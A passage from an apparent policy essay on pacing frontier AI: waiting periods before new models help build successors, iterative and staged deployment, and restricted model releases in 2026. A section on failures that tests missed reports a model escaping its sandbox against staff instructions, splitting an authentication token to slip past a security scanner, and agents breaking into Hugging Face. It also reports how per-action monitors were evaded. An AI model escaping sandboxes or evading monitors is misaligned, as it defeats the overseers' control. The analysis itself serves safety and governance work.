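The burden of proof also matters. Rodriguez says that the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A model with inconclusive test results fails if developers must show that their safeguards are sufficient, but passes if regulators must show that the model is too dangerous. OpenAI's proposal puts the burden on the developer. Amodei would let regulators block anything that poses an unacceptable risk, which leaves open what they should do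 when nobody knows the risk.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's fourth principle is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He distinguishes between using AI to help with research and letting a model build its successor without human involvement. He writes that today's models can't do the latter but may be able to soon.

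AI developers already routinely use their models to write code. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helps to build another.

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic bars its use in research on upcoming models for the first 14 days after training, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Safety and alignment work is exempt, so safety researchers can use the new model during that period while capabilities researchers use an older one.

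Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and admits that the wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require. He argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

The legal wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would have the same exemption. The wait would apply only to a much more capable model, whereas Anthropic's rule covers any model that advances the frontier.

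### How many generations fit in a year

The effect of a wait depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to build a successor once the new model starts to help. With no wait, about 6.1 generations fit in a year. A 14-day wait lengthens each generation to 74 days and reduces the number to 4.9. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, reduces it to 2.7.

The next table also shows what would happen if better AI systems shortened the work to 20 days, or to five.

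| Days of work per generation | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 4.6 |

A wait therefore has its greatest effect when progress is fastest. Even if building a successor took no time, a developer could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or five with a 75-day wait. This is the best argument for adopting a rule that does little at present. But under Anthropic's current rule, people would still have to study 26 new models a year, which is far too many if a proper study takes ten weeks.

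The length of the wait also determines how use of the best model is split between safety and capabilities work. If each generation takes 60 days of work in addition to the wait, safety researchers have exclusive use of the newest model for 19% of the year under the 14-day rule and 56% under a 75-day rule.

### Why a wait can make each step larger

Research continues during a waiting period. Staff can use the previous model to help look for better training methods, and whatever they find goes into the next model.

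Suppose the developer gains 2 points of capability in 60 days with the new model's help, and 1 point in 60 days with only the previous model. If its gains during the wait are added to those from the usual 60 days of work, the results are as follows.

| Wait | Generations a year | Size of each step | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 2.00 points | 12.2 points |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 2.23 | 11.0 |
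| 75 days | 2.7 | 3.25 | 8.8 |

The 75-day wait slows progress by 28% but makes each step 62% larger. The developer could keep its steps at 2 points by finishing each model sooner. It would gain 1.25 points during the wait and need another 22 or 23 days to gain the remaining 0.75. But then it would spend more of the year waiting, and its annual gain would fall to 7.5 points. A developer that wants to progress quickly would rather build fewer models with larger steps, because every model requires one wait, whatever the size of the improvement.

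The real numbers could be quite different, especially if each new model speeds up research more than the last. But the incentive exists whenever a new model speeds up research at all. A wait that applies to every new model should therefore come with a step limit.

Amodei's legal version creates the opposite incentive, because it applies only to much more capable models. Suppose regulators defined "much more capable" as 3 points better than the previous model. A developer could then take 2-point steps all year and gain the full 12.2 points without ever waiting. The steps would be small, but people would have no extra time to study them.

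Regulators could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. The second 2-point step would then bring the total to 4 points and trigger the rule. Anthropic once used a similar comparison to decide when a model needed a full safety assessment.

### Using only released models for research

Jacob Brinton proposed a different kind of wait in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November. Developers would be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal research, so they would have to wait until they released a model before using it for that work.

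Brinton estimates the current gap between internal and public models from a chart in METR's report on research at Anthropic. From late February to late September 2026, the company's best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index called AECI. Brinton thinks this lag makes it harder for outsiders to see what is happening and needlessly intensifies the race between developers. He thinks his rule would be clear, would not hurt developers' revenue much, and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

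Safety rules that begin at release miss any danger that arises earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that testing before release is normal for products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. An AI model can also do harm inside the company that made it. Brinton's rule would address part of this problem by keeping an unreleased model out of research.

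A model can be safe for public release but unsafe for internal research, or the reverse, so passing a safety test for one use is weak evidence that it would pass a test for the other. A model that would help a stranger build a weapon might be harmless if only vetted staff could use it. Another might behave well with customers but sabotage the training of its successor if it had access to the code.

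The rule would also pressure developers to release models early. In November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse. Under Brinton's rule, it would have had to keep those models out of its research too, so each week of delay would have set it back more.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* comes close to endorsing that outcome. It tentatively recommends against delaying a model's release without also slowing AI research, because otherwise the gap between internal and public models grows. Brinton's rule would automatically pair a delayed release with slower research.

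Brinton admits that his rule would not be enough on its own. A developer could release a model far more capable than its last and start using it for research the same day. The rule limits the gap between the models researchers use and those the public can use, but not how much capability increases from one model to the next.

### Vague triggers

None of these rules can work until someone decides exactly when they apply, and the proposals mostly leave this open. "Much more capable" could mean 3 points or 30. "Advances the frontier" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the best model anywhere, a developer that has fallen behind a rival could take a very large step and start using the new model at once. The developer might not know whether it was behind, since the rival's best model could be secret.

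OpenAI at least names a measure, but its scores are hard to compare between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that this matters little at first, because people most need to know how each company's new models compare with its own earlier ones. That comparison is enough to limit the steps between one company's successive models, but not to set a common ceiling across companies. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for saying it prefers capability evaluations without naming one that could be used instead.

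A missing number is a more serious problem for a threshold than for a waiting period. A law passed tomorrow could impose a 75-day wait on every new model, which would be crude but clear. A threshold restricts no one until it has a number. If developers choose that number only when they are close to reaching it, they will know exactly what they would give up under a strict limit.

It makes some sense not to fix everything yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could delay large benefits such as new cures for diseases. They recommend that the government prepare now for a possible slowdown by taking steps it would not much regret if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Agreeing on how to measure models would be one such step, since it is useful whether or not anyone sets a limit.

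### The power of the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

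*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, makes a similar point about Amodei's September essay. It cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that industries usually end up controlling the regulations meant to control them.

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small competitor would not need lawyers to comply with it until it caught up. He compares it to the rules for aircraft and medicines, which already let regulators keep a product off the market. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the regulations. The public would then still have some protection if industry captured the federal agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both state authority and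 liability.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI has the opposite worry. He says Anthropic's lobbyists are working for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays. Diario TI adds that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws. If the lobbyists succeed, the regulator will have too little power to enforce either capability thresholds or waiting periods.

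Officials would have much less discretion over a fixed wait than over thresholds. They would only have to establish when training ended and count the days, although Amodei would let an agency extend the wait. With thresholds, they would have to judge whether a company's safeguards were sufficient, and the company might lose billions of dollars if they said no.

OpenAI's plan avoids this concentration of power by leaving the standards to the companies, but someone still has to enforce them. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's own safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a common limit had the same exception, it would stop binding the other companies as soon as one broke it.

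### Ordinary research and the safety exemption

Some people in the industry think that waiting periods target the wrong thing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development, but warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to policies against the long-standing, ordinary use of AI in AI research. Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, would appear to forbid a programmer from asking the newest model to fix a bug in training code, even though doing so would not hand over control of the company.

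The programmer can still ask the previous model, however. If the step between the two models is small, the old one will be nearly as good, so the programmer will lose little by waiting. The programmer loses more after a large step, but that is also when people have the most to learn about the new model before relying on it.

The exemption for safety work is easier to abuse, because much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful. For example, a safety team might use the new model to find training tasks that reward cheating. Once engineers fix those tasks, the next model will learn to program better as well as more honestly. A company under pressure could label much of its research as safety work without telling an outright lie.

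A developer could also get around the waiting period without using the exemption. If the rule covers only finished models, engineers could use a checkpoint from the last week of training, which would be almost as capable. Or they could have the new model train the old one during a supposed safety project, then use the improved old model for research.

Removing the exemption would stop the first kind of abuse but also take the best model away from safety researchers. It would be better to let them use the new model from the first day, but keep the code, data and improved models they produced out of capabilities research until the waiting period ended. Someone outside the capabilities team could approve exceptions for urgent security repairs. The waiting period could also start with the first checkpoint that beat the company's previous best model, and restart if later training made the model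 substantially better. Someone would still have to read the records to find out which model had done which work.

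## Releasing models to the public in small steps

A developer's staff can't try everything that millions of customers will do with a model. Iterative deployment means releasing models often and in small steps, so that the developer can learn from those customers and society has time to adjust. OpenAI has made this one of its principles.

Advocates of releasing models in small steps argue that real use shows developers what their tests miss, and that society copes better with many small changes than with one large one. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a company might learn a great deal from its customers while schools, courts and employers fell further behind.

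### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It could write several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses that OpenAI feared, including fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI therefore released a much smaller version and withheld the full one. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

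Many academic researchers objected. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity.

OpenAI released three larger versions over the next nine months. The last column of the table, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, shows how credible people found each version's text in a survey by researchers at Cornell University.

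| Release in 2019 | Weights | Size compared with the previous version | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9x | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2x | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0x | 6.91 |

OpenAI in effect measured the last step, to the full model, by how much more convincing readers found the text. The score rose slightly, from 6.72 to 6.91, and OpenAI took the small rise as a reason to release the full model. It could get these scores without a public release because it had already given research partners access to the larger versions.

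Releasing GPT-2 publicly let OpenAI look for misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they watched forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. They warned that they could not easily see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

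The company chose who could study the larger versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice instead, partly so that auditors would not have to fear losing access if they report unflattering results.

The four stages made the public release gradual, but OpenAI had already gone from the previous model, GPT, to the full model in one step. It had built the full model, which had more than ten times as many weights as GPT, before it released the smallest version. The stages could still teach OpenAI how people would use a more capable model.

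### From one leap to many steps

Altman made both claims for iterative deployment in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wanted to release less powerful systems first so that people would face fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. A gradual transition would also give them time to experience the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes were fairly low. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment shifted.

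Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares, who published his objections in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. In the draft, Altman wrote that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a one-shot scenario. Soares replied that these releases would not help with the one-shot problems he expects, and Altman replaced "avoid" with "minimize" in the final version. Soares also found Altman's promise to change plans too vague to understand. Altman added only that it concerned plans "around continuous deployment".

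Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI gave a theoretical reason for the policy. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, developers could only practise for the leap, by treating current models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, each of which can teach developers about the next, so it regards deployment as an aid to safety.

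Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the decisions about GPT-2 and later accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment requires. He said that "none of it" depended on expecting a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

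The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its February announcement, OpenAI wrote about spam and fake news, not a leap to AGI. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they used findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is close to the principle OpenAI stated in 2025. But Brundage was defending his own work, and MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted staged release only in May 2019, after first withholding the full model.

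He worried more about how the new account of GPT-2 would affect later models. If people remember the caution of 2019 as a mistake, they may dismiss future concerns as alarmist and demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before delaying a release. That standard would allow the release of a model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, because the evidence of danger would be far from overwhelming.

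OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 on weaker evidence than Brundage feared it would require. According to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, Altman told CNBC that the model was only a little worse on some safety tests and posed no big, frightening danger, and that the decision was more a case of excessive caution. But his description is close to the one OpenAI now uses to play down its caution over GPT-2. The company also kept releasing other products. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it introduced an always-on agent and an upgrade to a different model the next day.

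### Failures that tests missed

OpenAI's July 2026 report on a long-running model gives a detailed case for the first claim. The model, which OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company's earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

OpenAI describes two main failures. The first happened on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. After an hour, it found a hole in its sandbox and posted the results.

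In the second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

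OpenAI's safeguards checked the model's actions one at a time, and each could look acceptable on its own. After withdrawing access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The company also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions.

OpenAI checked the changes with the replay described earlier, which covered a small set of situations. In one case the new safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI judged this case low-severity.

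The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no success rate, the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour, and the replay covered only situations the engineers already knew about. Later use is somewhat better evidence, because staff had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since they regained access.

This case supports the first claim, but it is a better argument for cautious internal use than for public release. OpenAI found the failures without involving customers, and could pause access because few people had it. The GitHub incident took place during an internal evaluation, so a more realistic test was enough to expose it.

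Internal use can still affect outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed its GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the new training method and used it, including Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. This leak was harmless, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. People learn from internal use only if they watch closely enough to notice what went wrong, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later.

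### What the public can add

Customers use models in ways that a developer's staff might not. For instance, ChatGPT users complained in April 2025 that an updated model praised even terrible ideas, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Meta withdrew a public demo of its Galactica language model within three days after people pointed out risks such as disinformation, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

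Releasing a model to more users also exposes rarer failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000. Employees who hold 1,000 conversations with it have only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, a full release will cause about 1,000 failures on the first day. A release to 1% of users will cause about ten, which is enough to reveal the problem with a hundredth of the harm. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, even the smaller release is unacceptable.

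Software companies already release products this way. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes canary releases, in which engineers send a small share of users' requests to a new model and compare the results. In a shadow deployment, the new model answers real requests but users never see its answers. Engineers use these methods because tests can't fully predict how a model will behave in real use, which independently supports OpenAI's first claim. But shadow deployment suits a chatbot better than an agent, because engineers can't see the full consequences of an agent's actions unless they let it act.

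Public use also shapes the next model, because people keep and share the outputs they like, and developers later collect some of these from the web as training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this process is equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards only the outputs users keep. The developer did not design this reward and may struggle to control it. If users keep flattering answers more often than others, for example, each new model may learn to flatter a little more. A rapid series of releases could then strengthen such a fault before the developer understands it.

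### Whether society adapts

The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Solaiman and colleagues hoped the staged release of GPT-2 would give researchers time to prepare for misuse and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. Researchers used the time to work on detecting machine-written text, and OpenAI helped by publishing examples from all four versions.

Their detectors were still not accurate enough. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a practical system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text. A detector that also misclassified 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

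In one group of readers, 72% judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. These results don't show whether readers had become more sceptical since February, because they compare responses to different texts, not the same readers' responses before and after a release. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that society had adapted either, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage.

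A good test would compare similar places, some of which received each model in turn while others received only the last. Researchers could measure how well schools detected cheating or how often people fell for scams. OpenAI cites no such comparison in its 2023 and 2025 statements. Its argument that gradual change is easier is plausible but rests mostly on common sense.

Adaptation also depends on how much time people have between steps. GPT-2's release stages were about three months apart, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. New laws and school curricula can take longer still. If new models arrive faster than that, the public may not have time to adapt even to small steps, and developers may not have time to finish their own safety studies.

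OpenAI's leaders seem to agree that gradual releases may not give society enough time. Altman wrote in 2023 that slowing down might be important for this reason. In June 2026, he and Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow frontier development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. By November, Altman thought it would be "very bad" if developers and the world treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

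### Releases that speed up rivals

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply to Altman's 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to act responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat. He argues that even chatbots that are harmless in themselves do damage by speeding up AI development. Forecasters had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years to prepare instead of twenty. Alexander thinks the forecasters overreacted, but he blames OpenAI for some of the acceleration.

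Releasing a model can itself speed up AI development. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that massively increased spending on language models. Rivals can also learn from a released model's outputs. Releasing models gradually may therefore make each public step smaller but bring the later, more dangerous steps sooner.

Alexander considers three arguments that OpenAI might make for moving quickly anyway:

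- A leading company could build up its lead now and spend it later, when alignment researchers have more dangerous models to study.
- If developers find the easy improvements in methods now, later progress will depend more on computing hardware, which grows slowly and is hard to hide.
- An early, frightening accident might persuade governments and companies to act while they still have time.

He doubts all three arguments. OpenAI's earlier leads had lasted only months, and the alignment researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study in existing models. The arguments also depend on companies and governments behaving much better in the future than they do now.

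Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that the Hugging Face attack influenced Altman's new willingness to consider a slowdown. This seems to strengthen the third argument, but the warning came from an internal test, so it is not a reason to release models to the public.

OpenAI's reply to the general objection is that safety and capability have to advance together. Altman wrote in the 2023 essay that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models, though he agreed that safety needed to progress faster relative to capability. This is a reason to build better models and let safety researchers use them, but it doesn't explain why the public needs them at the same time.

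### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore distinguishes deployment, which puts a finished system into use, from model release, which makes the trained model available for others to study or modify. OpenAI could shut down ChatGPT, but it gave up control of each version of GPT-2 when it published the weights.

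A plan to release a model in stages can fail if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and meant to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. thezvi thinks developers can responsibly release models more aggressively if they keep the weights private, because they then have better options when something goes wrong.

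Keeping a model's weights private does not undo harm that has already happened. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to dangerous capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It has suggested limiting such models to trusted users, or keeping them private and releasing only the tools they develop.

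### Learning before the next release

Alexander points out that Altman's argument for a gradual transition does not support rapid releases. A company that took it seriously would release a model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and then release the next. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

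In thezvi's view, releasing models in small steps works well only if developers also use what they learn to decide when to stop. This is a more practical standard than waiting until researchers have learned everything, which would probably mean waiting forever. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the policy works best when developers release models very often with only minor changes, and he doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always be so similar to its old ones.

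OpenAI withdrew the long-running model in 2026, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work. The company says this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Problems with models inside the company prompted both decisions, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop to give the public time to adapt.

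Iterative deployment also suits a company that wants to sell its models. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that deployment helps to "sustain the business" and that developing the technology further requires feedback from real work. thezvi thinks the policy is mainly a business decision that happens, for now, to be good for safety too. The business benefit gives the company a reason to keep releasing models even if the safety argument stops applying, though it doesn't make that argument wrong.

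Alexander therefore wants OpenAI to state firmer conditions for changing course. Before each release, for example, a company could name the failures that would make it withdraw the model and the questions it must answer before releasing the next one. Outsiders could then check whether the company had learned anything between releases.

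## More capable models and wider access to existing ones

A model release can be a capability step, which introduces a new capability, or an access increment, which changes who can use an existing one, at what price and with what restrictions. It can also be both or neither.

| | Narrow or unchanged access | Much wider access |
|---|---|---|
| **Large capability step** | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, for about 50 organisations | Claude Fable 5, June 2026, for the general public |
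| **Small capability step or none** | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026, for organisations that already had Mythos Preview | ChatGPT, November 2022, in a free chat window |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic launched them on the same day, but they are in different cells because their users had different models before. The public had never had access to a model like this. Organisations that already used Mythos Preview could expect one "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" what they had, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The price also fell by 60% for these organisations, so Mythos 5 is only an approximate example of "neither".

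### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). It used almost the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions. Programmers could already build on OpenAI's models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, but ChatGPT let anyone type questions into a web page for free.

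The people who made ChatGPT did not think it was a breakthrough. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the API models were "fundamentally the same technology, maybe with a small difference". Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, says in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team didn't want to oversell it as a big advance. John Schulman, who led the team, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that nobody at OpenAI was very excited, because GPT-4 had already finished training and was much smarter. Thirty or forty friends and relatives had tried the chatbot, and none of them raved about it.

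Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that, by some estimates, it had 100 million users by January 2023.

ChatGPT was also a small step up in capability. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, InstructGPT answered a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the US in 2015 as if this had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. Schulman thinks ChatGPT may have just passed a threshold in how rarely it made things up, but that it became popular mostly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality.

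DeepMind had recently built a chatbot called Sparrow that could also search the internet. It decided not to release Sparrow for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The public could therefore use ChatGPT but not Sparrow, regardless of how they compared in quality.

OpenAI's staff knew how capable ChatGPT was but badly underestimated how many people would use it. A limit on access could have slowed its spread. For example, if OpenAI had started with 40 testers and let the number of users grow at most tenfold between reviews, it would have needed seven stages to reach 100 million.

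### Cheaper, free and downloadable models

Price cuts widen access because more people can afford a model and existing customers can use it more. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50. Its November 2026 successor costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

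Suppose one attempt at a long hacking task takes 90 million tokens of input and 10 million of output. The attempt costs $3,500 at the Mythos Preview price and $1,120 at the latest price, so a person with $3,500 can make three attempts instead of one. If the model succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 30% to 66%, which is as useful to that person as a large improvement in the model.

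A free tier lets people use a model without paying, up to a limit. Developers also restrict access for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it until the company had enough computing capacity.

Publishing a model's weights widens access the most, since anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). GLM-5.3 gave the public a hacking ability close to the one Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations, although it did not surpass the best existing models at hacking.

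### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their most capable models in 2026, mainly because of what those models could do in cybersecurity.

| Model | Date | Who could use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from 2 June | Selected partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Everyone | An older model answers requests in risky fields |
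| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Selected partners only, with cyber safeguards lifted |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations, then paying customers | Strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers |

Mythos Preview "broadly outperforms" the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, whose launch partners included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. It also promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic widened access to the project without introducing a new model, as described in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

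A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Fable 5's users therefore got a model that was much better than Opus 4.8 at programming but, as long as the classifiers worked, no better at hacking. Safeguards like these let a developer choose how much the capability available to the public increases in each field. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way to use the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute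 made progress towards one in a brief test.

Access can also shrink suddenly. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because a US government order under export controls required it. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

OpenAI applied similar restrictions to GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It first gave access to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). API access cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of "alpha testers"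 can use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Two customers with the same subscription may also get different abilities, because Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

### What restrictions prevent and what they cost

The case for restricting Mythos Preview was strong. By early June, Glasswing's partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. The restricted release let defenders look for flaws first, though they still had to repair what they found. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

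The longer a developer holds a model back, the larger the jump in capability when the public gets it. If capability rises by 16 points a year, a four-month delay adds about 5 points to the jump. The developer can reduce it by releasing weaker models in the meantime. Anthropic's public Opus models had gone from version 4.6 to 4.8 by the time Fable 5 came out, but one early customer still reported a gain of 10 percentage points over Opus on its own analytics test. Anthropic chose which customers' comments to publish, so that gain may not be typical.

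Restrictions also reduce the number and variety of people who can report failures. Security engineers who use a model to search code are unlikely to discover that it gives bad medical advice or flatters lonely users. A small random sample of the public would be better at finding such problems than even a thousand of these engineers.

Testers who use a model without its safeguards also can't find out when those safeguards block harmless work. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be overcautious, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days partly to correct such mistakes. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Users were already frustrated by the staggered rollout, and Altman apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

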